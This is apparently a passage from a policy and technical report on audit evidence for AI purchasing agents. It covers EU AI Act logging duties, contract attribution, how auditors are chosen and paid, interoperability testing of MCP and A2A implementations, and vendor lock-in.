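| Claim in the draft | What the Act provides |
|---|---|
| Article 12(2) requires logging to conform to recognised standards or common specifications | Article 12(2) lists the purposes of logging and does not mention standards |
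| The logging duty takes effect in August 2026 | It takes effect in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 12(1) sets the six-month minimum for keeping logs | Articles 19 and 26 set it |
| Article 12(1)(c) requires a record of the period of each use | Article 12(3)(a) requires it, and only for remote biometric identification |

The date was largely right when the first version appeared in March, because the duties for Annex III systems were then due to start in August. The claim about standards was already wrong. It closely resembles a sentence in the Commission's 2021 proposal that the final Act left out. This error matters most to a company choosing a format, because it suggests that the law requires a standard one. Companies that follow an official European standard will be presumed to comply, but others may comply in different ways.

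An ordinary purchasing agent is very unlikely to count as high-risk. Annex III does not list buying goods from another company. The Omnibus also states that software used only for automation or convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety, so a purchasing agent would not normally be high-risk on that ground either. The Omnibus includes agentic AI in a list of codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems, but the code does not make an agent high-risk. This would change if the same agent screened individual freelancers or assessed a person's creditworthiness.

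Even for covered systems, a company may be free to delete its logs after six months, although the AI Office has five years from an infringement to act. The Office can order a company to keep documents, but only once it knows there is something to investigate.

### Whether the agent's contract binds the buyer

The buyer may still have to pay even if the supplier obtains every record and they confirm that the buyer cut the limit on Wednesday and its agent accepted on Thursday. In 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting. It is a template with no legal force until a state enacts it, but a useful guide to whether the buyer might have to pay.

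Under the Model Law, a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed what the software did. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing a system's actions, that procedure applies. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to take such actions. For the server purchase, the marketplace's rules might attribute to each member any acceptance signed with that member's registered key. Without such a rule, the acceptance would still be attributed to the buyer, who used the agent to buy servers.

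The Model Law also bars the other party from relying on an action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that. The buyer might struggle to meet the first condition, since its own software checked the limit only once. It would almost certainly fail the second, because nobody had told the supplier about the cut and the agent's token still covered $14,000.

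The cut is decisive for the buyer's internal inquiry, but between the two companies what the supplier knew matters more, so the auditor should look for evidence of that. If the buyer's agent had mentioned the lower limit on Wednesday evening, the supplier's position would be much weaker. A court would then have to decide whether a company knows whatever its agent has read.

Singapore's Court of Appeal dealt with a related problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), in which trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. The majority decided whether one side had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake by looking at what its programmer had known, and let the trades stand. That approach suits a program with fixed rules but is harder to apply to a language model, whose developers did not write the rule that led it to accept a price.

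### When no one controls the whole trail

In some designs, whoever operates the orchestration layer (the software that assigns tasks to agents and passes messages between them) is responsible for keeping the audit trail coherent. This works well inside one company because the operator can see every handoff, attach the same identifier to every record and block any agent that does not keep logs.

No organisation has that reach in the federated and open tiers that Reid and colleagues describe. They warn that some failures arise between agents, where no single organisation's controls can reach them, and that individual companies and voluntary coalitions cannot close some of the gaps.

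The two views conflict only if someone applies the first outside a single company. In the server purchase, the marketplace is the closest thing to an orchestrator. It could keep a coherent trail of the offer and the acceptance, but it cannot see the buyer's access system, where the cut took place. It could require members to log such changes and produce the logs in a dispute. If the agents had met on the open web, there would be no marketplace to keep a trail or set rules, and the supplier would depend on its own records and a court.

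### Choosing and paying the auditor

An auditor needs to be independent of both companies, and so does whoever records and stores the evidence. Sharif's August version recommends that, above the lowest levels of trust, a component separate from the agent write the records and sign them with its own key, on the grounds that such a component has no incentive to omit or alter anything. This separates the records from the agent's interests, but if the buyer runs the gateway that writes the log, one side of the dispute still controls the records.

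In *SCITT AI Agent Execution*, Emirdag (2026) takes the stricter position that an outside party should hold the evidence, because operators can change logs they control. *AGTP-LOG* (2026) likewise contrasts its design with systems in which the audited party helps write the audit trail. Both are still Internet-Drafts.

Auditors usually have a conflict of interest, because the company being audited chooses them, pays them and decides whether to hire them again. The best evidence that this distorts audits is a two-year experiment on pollution audits of industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Under the normal system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed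 fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants then polluted less.

A marketplace could copy most of this by charging a small levy on each deal, drawing an auditor at random from an approved list and having a second auditor repeat a sample of the work. If the marketplace earns commission from suppliers, it would also need to stay out of choosing the auditor. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve alone.

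Outside a marketplace, the two companies could split the audit fee or make the losing side pay. Splitting it is simple but lets a large company wear down a small one with repeated requests. If the loser pays, a small supplier with a good case may not dare to request an audit. As a compromise, the company that requests the audit could pay first and recover the money if the auditor finds that the other side broke the rules or withheld records.

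The list of auditors should exclude firms with a stake in the result. A company that sold either side its logging software would be judging its own product. An insurer that covers the buyer's agent may have to pay if the auditor finds the agent at fault. Card networks already apply a similar rule. After a suspected theft of card data, they can require the merchant to hire an approved forensic investigator, and the investigator cannot be a firm that recently assessed the merchant's security.

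### Minimum clauses for two organisations

Two companies can settle most of these questions in a one-page agreement. The wording below is an example that lawyers would have to adapt to the countries involved, and it has not been tested in a dispute between agents.

1. **Records kept.** Each company will keep a signed record of every offer, acceptance and receipt, and of every change in what its agent may do. Before its agent commits to a price, a system other than the agent will check the current limit and record the result.
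2. **Retention.** Each company will keep these records, and the keys and secrets needed to check them, for six years. Once either company gives notice of a dispute, both will stop deleting anything related to it.
3. **Access.** Either company may call for an auditor from the agreed list. The auditor may see every record of the deal and the full history of each agent's authority during the negotiation, but will show the other company only the findings and the records that support them.
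4. **Shared vocabulary.** Words in the agents' messages have the meanings in the attached vocabulary, in the version that applied on the day of the deal.
5. **Deadline.** Within two working days of a request, each company will give the auditor a hash of its complete set of records. It will hand over the records themselves within ten.
6. **Missing records.** If a company cannot produce a record that it agreed to keep, the auditor will assume that the record supported the other company's account, unless other evidence shows otherwise.

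The six years in the second clause match the usual time limit for suing over a contract in England. In most US states the limit for a sale of goods is four years. A company that kept its logs for only the six months the AI Act requires could be sued long after deleting the records it needed to defend itself.

Data protection law may still require a company to erase personal details earlier. Sharif's draft allows for this with a "tombstone", which replaces a record's contents but preserves its hash and the reason for the deletion. A company could misuse this to remove an awkward record, so the sixth clause should treat a tombstone as a missing record unless the other side or a neutral custodian still has a copy of the original.

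In the server purchase, the sixth clause would prevent the buyer from relying on a cut it could not document. If the buyer failed to produce Wednesday's record, the auditor would treat the limit as $20,000. The clause is weaker when producing the record would harm the buyer more than the auditor's assumption. A buyer whose log showed false cuts in 40 earlier negotiations would rather lose $14,000 than produce it. In that case, the companies need a larger penalty for withholding records, or a marketplace that can suspend the buyer until it produces them.

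## Guaranteeing that independent implementations agree

An audit clause gives the auditor both companies' records, but the auditor still needs software that can check them. The buyer and the supplier may have bought their recording software from different vendors, and the auditor may use a third product. Suppose the supplier's verifier passed the $14,000 acceptance in September and the auditor's verifier rejects it in March. The supplier relied on that acceptance when it shipped the servers and may now be unable to prove the sale, even though both vendors advertised their products as interoperable. An interoperability guarantee replaces that advertising claim with an explicit, testable promise that one implementation can check evidence produced by another.

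### Five promises behind one word

"Interoperable" can refer to any of five promises, and each needs its own test.

| Promise | In the server purchase | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Records can be parsed | The auditor's software reads the price from either company's record | Each product reads every other product's records, and the tester compares the values with known answers |
| Signatures verify | The auditor's software confirms that the buyer's key signed the acceptance | Each product checks genuine records, altered copies and records signed with the wrong key |
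| Fields mean the same | Both products take "limit" to be the limit in force at the moment of acceptance | Each product answers questions about an invented deal, such as "How much could the agent spend at 15:30 on Thursday?" |
| Two auditors reach the same finding | Both conclude that the price exceeded the limit | Auditors work separately on the same case files, under the same rules |
| Old records still verify | The 2026 acceptance still passes in 2032 | Before each upgrade, the vendor reruns an archive of records from every earlier version |

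Parsing and signature checks are the easiest to test because a program can check the answers. Comparing auditors takes more care because they can agree by chance. If 90% of the case files support the company's claim, two auditors who ignored the files and each wrote "supported" at random 90% of the time would still agree on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²). The test therefore needs plenty of cases where the evidence contradicts the claim or leaves it undecided. Both auditors must also use the same standard of fault, since a different standard can reverse the finding.

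Audit systems need to keep supporting old records, because an auditor cannot ask the buyer to sign a disputed acceptance again six years later. Messaging protocols can often drop that support, since both sides can upgrade and send the message again.

### Testing every pair

The guarantee that matters most for a dispute covers every combination of products. For every implementation *i* and every verifier *j*, verifier *j* must accept every valid record made by *i* and reject every invalid one. If V<sub>j</sub>(r) is the verdict of verifier *j* on record *r*, then

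V<sub>j</sub>(r) = accept, if and only if r is valid under the specification.

The specification has to define which records are valid, and the testers must write down the correct verdict for each record before they run the tests. Otherwise, they could accept a wrong verdict because five products out of six gave it. Because a good product does not normally produce invalid records, the testers also have to create some, for example by changing a price after signing or removing a required field before signing.

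Six implementations give 6 × 5 = 30 ordered pairs. The order matters because the supplier's implementation may read the buyer's records correctly while the buyer's fails to read the supplier's. If each implementation supplies 200 test records and the other five read them all, there are 6 × 200 × 5 = 6,000 checks, which would take a minute at ten milliseconds each. A seventh implementation adds 12 pairs and 2,400 checks. If each of the original six also has an older version still in use, there are 12 versions to test, with 132 pairs and 26,400 checks, which would take under five minutes.

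The pattern of failures helps to locate the fault. If all five verifiers reject valid records from one product, that product probably writes them incorrectly. If one verifier rejects valid records from all the other products, that verifier is probably at fault. If about half the verifiers accept a record and the rest reject it, the specification may be ambiguous.

A clean result across 6,000 checks is limited evidence about any one pair of implementations, because each pair has exchanged only 200 records. Even if those records were a random sample of real trade, the pair's true failure rate could be as high as about 1.5%, at the 95% confidence level. For two companies with 10,000 transactions a year, that would be about 150 failed records a year. Testers can do better than a random sample by deliberately including awkward cases, such as a price with many decimal places or a deal that closes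 as the clocks change.

### Records that should fail

A verifier that accepts everything would pass any test made up only of valid records, but its results would be useless as evidence because it would also let through a forged acceptance.

A dishonest company could exploit even a small disagreement between implementations over which records are valid. Suppose the specification requires a currency, and the buyer's agent signs an acceptance for 14,000 without one. The supplier's software fills in US dollars and accepts the record, so the supplier ships the servers. The auditor's software rejects the record as incomplete. A buyer that knew how both products behaved could deliberately omit the currency from every acceptance, then dispute any deal it no longer wanted.

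Software that agents already use has faults of this kind. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used set of rules for connecting agents to outside tools and data. Most developers rely on its official software development kits (SDKs), libraries that build and check the messages. The preprint *MCPGuard* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the Python and TypeScript SDKs with the November 2025 specification and sent them messages that broke its rules. It confirmed 13 gaps in the Python SDK and 19 in the TypeScript one, which the SDKs' developers reproduced. The same versions had passed all 42 applicable checks in MCP's own test suite.

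In one case, the specification allowed a number from 0 to 1 and the Python SDK accepted 1,001. In another type of gap, the SDK filled in a missing required field with a default value, so the application could not tell that the field had been missing. For 22 of the rules about what a message may contain, at least one of the two SDKs did not enforce the rule. The SDKs disagreed on 17 of these, with one enforcing the rule and the other not.

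Sun and colleagues explain that the existing suites mostly send valid messages. A test program built on an official SDK may also block a malformed message before it reaches the product under test. They therefore used a plain web client to test 32 public servers. All 32 accepted malformed web addresses in two descriptive fields. Of the 21 servers that could handle a request for a specific resource, 15 rejected a malformed identifier, so some applications had added their own checks.

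Nearly half of the 32 gaps concerned the format of web addresses, and none involved an audit record. The study is good evidence that a perfect score can hide disagreements over invalid input, but it does not show how often audit products would disagree.

### Optional features and older versions

Two products can both follow a specification and still fail to produce usable evidence together because their vendors chose different options. For example, Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail* draft makes signatures optional. If the buyer's product omits them and the supplier's verifier doesn't require them, both products conform, but the supplier has no proof of who accepted the price. The audit architecture by Kühlewind and Birkholz calls for at least one of two encoding families, so one vendor could choose the first and another the second.

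A format with ten independent options allows 1,024 combinations, and a test of six products covers at most six of them. *Compatibility at a Cost* (2026), a preprint, counted 275 clauses in a 2025 version of MCP and classed only 21.5% as binding on every implementation. The others were recommendations or options, or applied only to products that used a particular feature. This flexibility probably helped MCP to spread, since developers of a simple tool can ignore most of the specification, but it also means that calling a product "compliant with MCP" gives little information about it.

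Falling back to an older version causes a similar problem. When two programs connect, they usually agree on a version both support. Suppose version 2 of an audit format includes the agent's spending limit in the signed record and version 1 does not. Both companies' products pass the tests for both versions, but an old setting on the supplier's side makes them use version 1. The deal goes through and every record is valid, but none contains the limit. An attacker who can alter the opening messages may be able to force the same result.

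The companies can prevent this by agreeing on a profile, which is a fixed set of options with a minimum version. Their software should reject any deal that uses an earlier version, and each signed message should include the version and options in use. The interoperability guarantee should specify the same profile, the exact product versions tested, and the test date.

### Test suites and certification

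A conformance suite checks one product against the specification, whereas an interoperability test checks products against each other. Companies need both, because two products with the same bug can exchange records without error while violating the specification.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) now has a fairly strict process for keeping its test suite up to date. MCP changes through proposals called SEPs, and its *Conformance tests required for final SEPs* requires a test before any SEP that changes the protocol's observable behaviour can be finalised. A file must link every "must" and "should" in the proposal to a check, or explain why there is no check. Failing a "should" produces only a warning, and features that a product "may" include need no test. If a test contradicts the specification, the specification prevails, and a disputed test does not count until the maintainers resolve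 the dispute.

The July 2026 revision of MCP was the first to require these tests, according to a conference abstract by Carleton (2026), one of the protocol's maintainers. The abstract also announced a hosted service that lets companies test their deployed systems. Sun and colleagues studied an earlier revision, so their results do not measure the effect of the new rule. The rule might not close every gap they found, because it does not apply to features finalised earlier. A limit that appears only in the machine-readable definition of a message, and not in a sentence with "must", could also be missing from the file.

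Certification adds a public statement of the result and a consequence for failing. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* sorts the official SDKs into three tiers. The top tier requires a 100% pass rate and the middle tier requires 80%. A working group can demote an SDK whose tests fail for four weeks in a row. The SDKs' own maintainers run the tests and publish the results.

Those percentages would need changing for audit products. With an 80% threshold, a product could pass overall while failing every signature test, if those tests made up less than a fifth of the suite. MCP's percentages also exclude skipped tests, experimental features and older versions that the SDK doesn't claim to support. A certificate for audit software should require products to pass every signature and rejection test, and require the suite to include old records.

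### Web SQL and the need for a second implementation

Testing many products proves little if they all contain the same code. Suppose four of the six audit products use one vendor's verification library and the other two vendors wrote their own. Of the 30 ordered pairs of products, 12 would only test that library against itself. All 12 tests would miss any mistake in the library, and the vendors might take the mistake for the correct behaviour.

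This is one reason standards bodies ask for independent implementations. The IETF requires at least two that work together before a specification can reach the higher of its two levels of standard. A Proposed Standard, such as the SCITT architecture, does not have to meet that requirement.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, stopped work on the Web SQL specification in 2010. Web SQL would have let web pages store data in the browser and search it with SQL, a common database language. Every browser maker interested in implementing it used the same free database program, SQLite. W3C's *Web SQL Database* (2010) stated that the work had "reached an impasse" because it needed several independent implementations to continue.

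The shared program had hidden a gap in the specification, which left the exact form of SQL to be defined in a future version. Mozilla's *Beyond HTML5* (2010) pointed out that SQLite was a product rather than a specification, and that its manual was the best available description of the SQL it supported. According to Chrome for Developers' *Deprecating and removing Web SQL*, the last version of the standard required browsers to copy the SQL of SQLite 3.6.19. An independent implementation would have had to reproduce that release, including any quirks that web pages relied on.

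In a 2011 mailing-list discussion, Sicking, a Mozilla engineer, raised a problem with relying on SQLite alone. Browser makers had to adopt new releases to fix serious bugs, but SQLite did not promise that future releases would treat every command the same way. Unlike a company that can retest its own software after an upgrade, a browser maker cannot retest every page on the web.

Others thought the W3C had made a mistake, and Maynard (2011) called it a "catastrophic failure" of the process that a standard was abandoned because the software behind it was too good. The objection has some force, because developers lost a feature that already worked. But the W3C's caution seems right for audit records. An auditor may need to check a record years after its vendor has closed or changed its software, and is much more likely to succeed if there is a written specification that a second team has already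 implemented.

### What exists for agents

Most current work on interoperability between agents covers the messages they exchange, not the evidence they leave behind.

| Work | State in autumn 2026 | Does it cover audit evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| MCP conformance suite | In use | No, only messages and other behaviour that the other side can observe |
| Agent2Agent test kits | In use, with some checks still planned | No, only messages |
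| FIDO Alliance | Working towards open standards | Partly: proof that a person authorised an agent, and within what limits |
| IETF | SCITT is a Proposed Standard; the agent audit formats are individual drafts | Yes, but the audit architecture's planned work includes no test suite |
| NIST | Ten design principles, with a practice guide to follow | As a principle, without a record format or tests |

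Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for messages between agents, which Google developed and handed to the Linux Foundation. The A2A Project maintains a compatibility kit that tests a single implementation. A newer kit, described in the A2A Project's *ITK* (2026), comes close to the pairwise test by sending one nested instruction through a group of agents so that each agent contacts every other agent exactly once. In May 2026, the newer kit had reference agents for Python and Go, each in two versions, which gives 12 ordered pairs. It confirmed that messages got through, but tests of errors and of whether messages fitted the specification were still planned. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* also listed an interoperability specification among the plans for the protocol.

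Even the tools that check whether implementations follow a specification can disagree. An A2A agent publishes an agent card, a file that lists its name, abilities and address. Lane (2026), in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, searched about 20,000 websites and found cards from 65 providers, only ten of which passed every check. Lane counted the field name `supportedInterfaces` as a fault, expecting `additionalInterfaces` instead. But specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists `supportedInterfaces` as a required field, so Lane's checker seems to have applied a rule from an older version and may have failed some correct cards. Lane also found that fifteen of the providers had published their card at an address that current software no longer searches, which does not depend on the disputed rule.

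The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is working on proof of a person's consent. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), the alliance's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, calls for standards that let merchants and banks verify who authorised an agent and within what limits, and that let the person withdraw the authority. For the server purchase, such a standard could make it possible to prove that the manager granted the authority. Shikiar does not propose a format for recording what the agent did afterwards.

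The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. According to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, the initiative aims to support industry-led standards and open-source protocols, and to fund and conduct research on agent security and identity. NIST asked for comments on agent security and on a paper about agent identity, and planned meetings with particular industries from April. A later project deals with barriers to adopting agents in healthcare, finance and education, according to GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up*.

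NIST has included auditing in its identity work from the start. Biometric Update's *NCCoE seeks input on project to apply identity, authorization standards* reported that NIST asked about auditing and non-repudiation in its February paper. The paper drew more than 600 responses. On 27 October, NIST published ten principles based partly on those responses in a post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026). The principles include recording an agent's actions in a tamper-evident trail that the agent cannot alter, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten, and plans demonstrations and a practice guide. Two companies could both follow the audit-trail principle today and still be unable to read each other's records.

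Missing standards may be a bigger problem than competing ones. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, found less direct duplication between the W3C's and the IETF's AI work than one might expect. But each group can finish its own part without anyone testing whether a grant made under one standard, a message sent under another and a log receipt issued under a third together give an auditor usable evidence.

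### When payment networks recognise each other's agents

Ant International, a payments company, announced a joint Know-Your-Agent framework with Mastercard and Visa in September 2026. Each company had already published its own protocol for purchases by agents. According to Biometric Update's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, the three will share principles and certification requirements, link each agent to a validated operator, cardholder or organisation, and monitor agents after certification. Each network will keep its own process for verifying agents and making decisions about them.

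This is a form of mutual recognition, and it should save an agent's operator from proving the same facts three times. If the framework works as described, an auditor can also expect a certified agent to have an identifiable operator and the networks to have applied similar requirements. In the server purchase, that would make it harder for the buyer to deny that the agent was its own.

The framework deliberately leaves approval decisions to each network, so the auditor cannot assume that an agent approved by one network would be approved by another, even if both follow the shared principles. Certification, like any other credential, also does not establish that the agent still had authority to make a particular purchase.

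Records can also disagree because news of a suspension takes time to reach other networks. Suppose one network suspends an agent at 11:00, and a second network, which had relied on the first's certification, receives the news at 14:00. For a purchase at noon, the first network's records show a suspended agent and the second's show a certified one. Both records accurately reflect the information each network had at noon. The auditor needs the time of the suspension, the time the second network received the news, and any agreement about how quickly the networks must pass it on.

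An auditor should therefore treat recognition as a pointer to evidence. A useful record would state which network verified the agent, when, under which version of the requirements, and what the second network checked for itself. The published description does not mention such a shared record, or any right for an outside auditor to see the evidence behind a network's decision.

### One format or many translators

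Companies that use different audit formats can agree on a single one or translate between them. A single format avoids translation errors but requires everyone to agree on it and change their software. Translators let companies keep the systems they have. Translating directly between every pair of six formats would take 30 translators, one for each direction. Translating through a common format would take only 12, one into it and one out of it for each of the six.

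Translation is a serious problem for evidence because it breaks signatures. Suppose the buyer's agent signs `{"price":14000}` and the supplier's format calls the same field "amount". In the earlier toy signature system, the original record has the hash 37 and the signature 38. The translated record, `{"amount":14000}`, has the hash 7. A verifier still gets 37 from the signature, which doesn't match 7, so it rejects the record even though the translation is faithful.

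Canonicalisation standardises how a program writes a record but not what the fields are called, so it does not help when implementations use different field names. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, version 1.0 of A2A canonicalises agent cards before signing them. Renaming a field in a signed card would still invalidate the signature.

Companies have three main ways around this.

- *The translator signs the new record.* The signature is valid, but it proves only what the translator wrote. The buyer can say that the translator got the price wrong.
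- *The agent signs both versions.* Each company gets a signed record in its own format. If the two versions differ, the companies need a rule about which one prevails.
- *The translator attaches the original.* It signs a statement that links the hash of the original to the translation and names the translation rules it used. The auditor can check the buyer's signature on the original and repeat the translation.

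Attaching the original is the safest choice for most disputes, because nobody has to trust the translator to report the price or the signature correctly. The auditor still needs software that can read the original format, however old it is.

A translator also cannot supply facts that the original format left out. Sharif's format has no standard field for the principal or the spending limit, so a translation into Kühlewind and Birkholz's format would have no values for those fields. If a translator filled them with defaults, the auditor could mistake the defaults for evidence, so translators should mark such fields as missing.

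Vendors can test for lost information by translating a record into another format and back, then comparing the result with the original. This catches a dropped field but can miss an error that the return translation reverses. For example, if two formats define the "parent" field differently, a translator might copy it unchanged in both directions. The final record would match the original, but the intermediate version would show the wrong cause. Vendors therefore also need to check what the translated record means, using an invented deal for which they already know the correct answers.

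A reasonable compromise is a single small format for the evidence that passes between companies, with translators for everything else. The shared format would cover the offer, the acceptance, the receipts and the agent's authority, and both companies would keep the original signed bytes. Each could still log its agent's internal work however it liked. Kühlewind and Birkholz similarly want delegation records that cross between organisations to contain enough detail for either side's auditing service to understand them without access to the other's systems. A small format would be easier for a second team to implement from the written rules, and would leave fewer options for the pairwise test to cover.

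## Lock-in and shared faults when one implementation dominates

A written specification and a good test suite let companies choose among several audit products, but those companies may all choose the same one. No audit product for agents dominates yet, because the record formats are still drafts. The protocols that carry agents' messages are further along, and a few large companies already maintain much of the software for them.

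If the same happens with audit software, companies could face lock-in, where leaving a product costs so much that its users stay even when a better one exists. They could also face shared faults, because a mistake in a verifier that everyone uses will mislead everyone in the same way.

### How one product comes to dominate an open specification

*Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) models markets in which a product becomes more valuable as more people use it. Suppose 200 companies buy and sell servers, 170 keep their evidence on platform A and 30 on platform B, and neither platform can check the other's records. A newcomer that values each company it can deal with at $100 a year gets $17,000 a year in value from joining A and $3,000 from joining B. To win that customer, B would have to make up the $14,000 difference with a lower price or better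 quality. If the platforms could check each other's records, the newcomer would get $20,000 a year from either one and could choose on price and quality.

In Katz and Shapiro's model, buyers choose according to how large they expect each network to become, so a product can win because people expect it to. They also found that firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose compatibility, even when it would benefit the market as a whole. The leading audit vendor would therefore have a reason to support the open specification in public while adding features that only its own verifier can read.

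A leading product can also displace the specification without anyone intending it. If platform A fills in US dollars whenever a record lacks the required currency, developers who test only against A may start leaving the currency out, and A will still accept their records. A new product that follows the specification then rejects those records. Its customers conclude that the product is faulty, so its developers will probably copy A.

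Something similar happened on the web in the early 2000s, when Internet Explorer had over 90% of the browser market and many sites relied on its quirks. Firefox and Chrome ended that dominance within about a decade, and site owners rewrote their pages. Nobody can rewrite an old audit record this way, because any change invalidates the signature.

A company's past audit records can tie it to its audit software vendor. Farrell and Klemperer (2007), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, survey research on markets where customers find it costly to switch. Vendors in these markets often compete hard for new customers with low prices, then use their power over existing ones. A company that leaves an ordinary business software vendor can usually take its data along, but one that leaves an audit software vendor may be able to copy every file and still be unable to prove anything with the copies. This can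 happen if the vendor holds the old public keys, answers requests for log proofs only from subscribers, or licenses the only verifier that reads the format. Leaving becomes harder with every deal the company records.

Economists disagree about how often lock-in keeps a worse product in place. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) re-examined the best-known example, the QWERTY keyboard, and found little good evidence that the rival layout was better. A dominant audit product might be the best one available. Whether or not it is, a company can still work out what it would lose by leaving it.

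### When it pays to leave

A simple rule is to leave only if

G > M + C + H

where G is the gain from the new product, M the cost of migrating, C the profit from counterparties lost in the move, and H the cost of losing access to verifiable history.

In this invented example, a supplier and 170 of its 200 counterparties use platform A. Moving to platform B would save the supplier $60,000 a year, so the saving over three years, G, is $180,000. Migration would cost $50,000.

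Each counterparty brings in $9,000 of profit over the three years. If A's users can't check records made on B, each of the 170 would need a second product to keep dealing with the supplier. If a fifth of them (34) refuse, C is $306,000. The supplier also expects 12 disputes about past sales, worth $14,000 each on average. If it loses half of them only because it lacks verifiable records, H is $84,000.

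| | Nothing is portable | Old records are portable | Old and new records are portable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migration | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Lost counterparties | $306,000 (34 leave) | $306,000 (34 leave) | $18,000 (2 leave) |
| Lost history | $84,000 | $5,000 (export and storage) | $5,000 (export and storage) |
| Total cost | $440,000 | $361,000 | $73,000 |
| Gain | $180,000 | $180,000 | $180,000 |
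| Decision | Stay | Stay | Leave |

Exporting old records doesn't change the answer by itself. The supplier also needs A's users to accept the records it will make on B. Even if it kept its old records, it could afford to lose only 13 of its 170 counterparties on A, because losing a fourteenth would bring the total cost to $181,000.

The calculation also shows how much power the platform has. If nothing is portable, A could raise the supplier's fees by almost $87,000 a year before the supplier had reason to leave. If everything is portable, the supplier would be $107,000 better off on B, so A would have to cut its price or improve to keep the supplier.

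If all 170 counterparties moved to B together, the supplier wouldn't lose any of them. But each company has to decide without knowing what the others will do, and the first to move bears most of the risk. The supplier could also keep a read-only subscription to A for its old records, which would limit H to the subscription price set by A.

### Who writes the agent protocols and their software

Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data. According to Enterprise AI World's *The Linux Foundation Announces the Formation of the Agentic AI Foundation*, MCP was one of the Agentic AI Foundation's three founding projects, along with Block's goose and OpenAI's AGENTS.md. MCP's announcement of the move to the foundation is dated 9 December 2025.

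The main transfer in 2026 was that of Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google had given to the Linux Foundation in June 2025. On 17 August 2026, Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) announced that the Agentic AI Foundation would host A2A. The Linux Foundation also hosts the Agentic AI Foundation, so A2A moved between two parts of the same organisation. By then the Agentic AI Foundation also hosted agentgateway, which would be a convenient place to write audit records because it routes agents' traffic and applies policies to it.

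The foundation's broad membership grew from fewer than 40 at its launch (Axios, *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*, 2026) to 247 by 13 August (Linux Foundation, *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members*, 2026). American Express and JPMorgan Chase had joined by February, and Visa joined that summer.

The Agentic AI Foundation argues that neutral governance removes the risk that one vendor's product decisions will determine what happens to a protocol others depend on. The argument is reasonable for A2A. According to A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Governance*, eight companies each held one seat on A2A's steering committee in March 2026, and the committee decided by majority vote. The companies were Google, Microsoft, Cisco, Amazon Web Services, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM Research. The charter provides for a permanent arrangement from about December 2026, unless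 the committee chooses another date.

Anthropic has more influence than any other company over the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Under the protocol's published governance rules, two lead maintainers, both Anthropic employees, have the final say and can veto any decision by the other maintainers. Only they can propose changes to the governance rules, though two-thirds of the eight core maintainers must approve any change. The core group also includes staff of Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Google. Seats belong to individuals rather than employers, so a maintainer's change of job can shift the balance between companies without a vote.

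Anthropic also maintained MCP's official Python and TypeScript SDKs in 2025, according to Hugging Face's *MCP Course*, while Microsoft maintained the C# SDK, JetBrains the Kotlin SDK, and the Spring AI team the Java SDK. Google helps to maintain the Go SDK. The Python and TypeScript SDKs seem to attract the most interest, with 22,562 and 12,150 GitHub stars in May 2026, according to *All Repositories*, a tracker of MCP's projects.

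Stars count people who bookmarked a project and don't measure use. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put downloads of MCP's SDKs at over 400 million a month. That figure isn't broken down by SDK, and automated build systems often download the same package many times. It is therefore unclear what share of working agents depends on any one SDK.

Large companies build on the official code. GitHub's MCP server has to work with both old and new versions of the protocol, and GitHub (2026) relied on a wrapper in the Go SDK to support both ways of logging users in. This saved work, but a bug in the wrapper would have become a bug in GitHub's server. The official Model Context Protocol's *Go SDK* page also recommends several independent Go SDKs as viable alternatives, but the working group that coordinates and grades the official SDKs does not cover them.

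A single project maintains official A2A SDKs in five languages, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon have built the protocol into their cloud platforms. A company that runs its agents on one of these platforms may therefore use A2A without choosing an implementation.

Neutral ownership of a specification doesn't create rival implementations. A foundation can hold the trademark and run the votes, but somebody still has to pay a second team to implement the specification. The World Wide Web Consortium, a neutral body, hosted the Web SQL specification, and every interested browser maker used SQLite to implement it.

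Audit features may become concentrated in one vendor's extension to MCP. *The Official MCP 2026 Roadmap Names the Enterprise Gaps* (Dumbris, 2026), a developer's reading of the March roadmap, says the maintainers planned to handle audit trails through extensions instead of the core protocol. In August, *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reported significant progress on all four of the March priorities, including readiness for large companies. Extensions keep the core simple, but if several vendors each write their own audit extension, the vendor with the most customers could set the format in practice without a foundation vote.

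### Who controls the supporting services

An auditor also depends on services outside these protocols, and different companies dominate each of them.

| Service | Who controls it | What an auditor could lose if it closed |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Each company's identity provider, often a large vendor such as Microsoft or Okta | Old public keys, and evidence that nobody had cancelled a credential |
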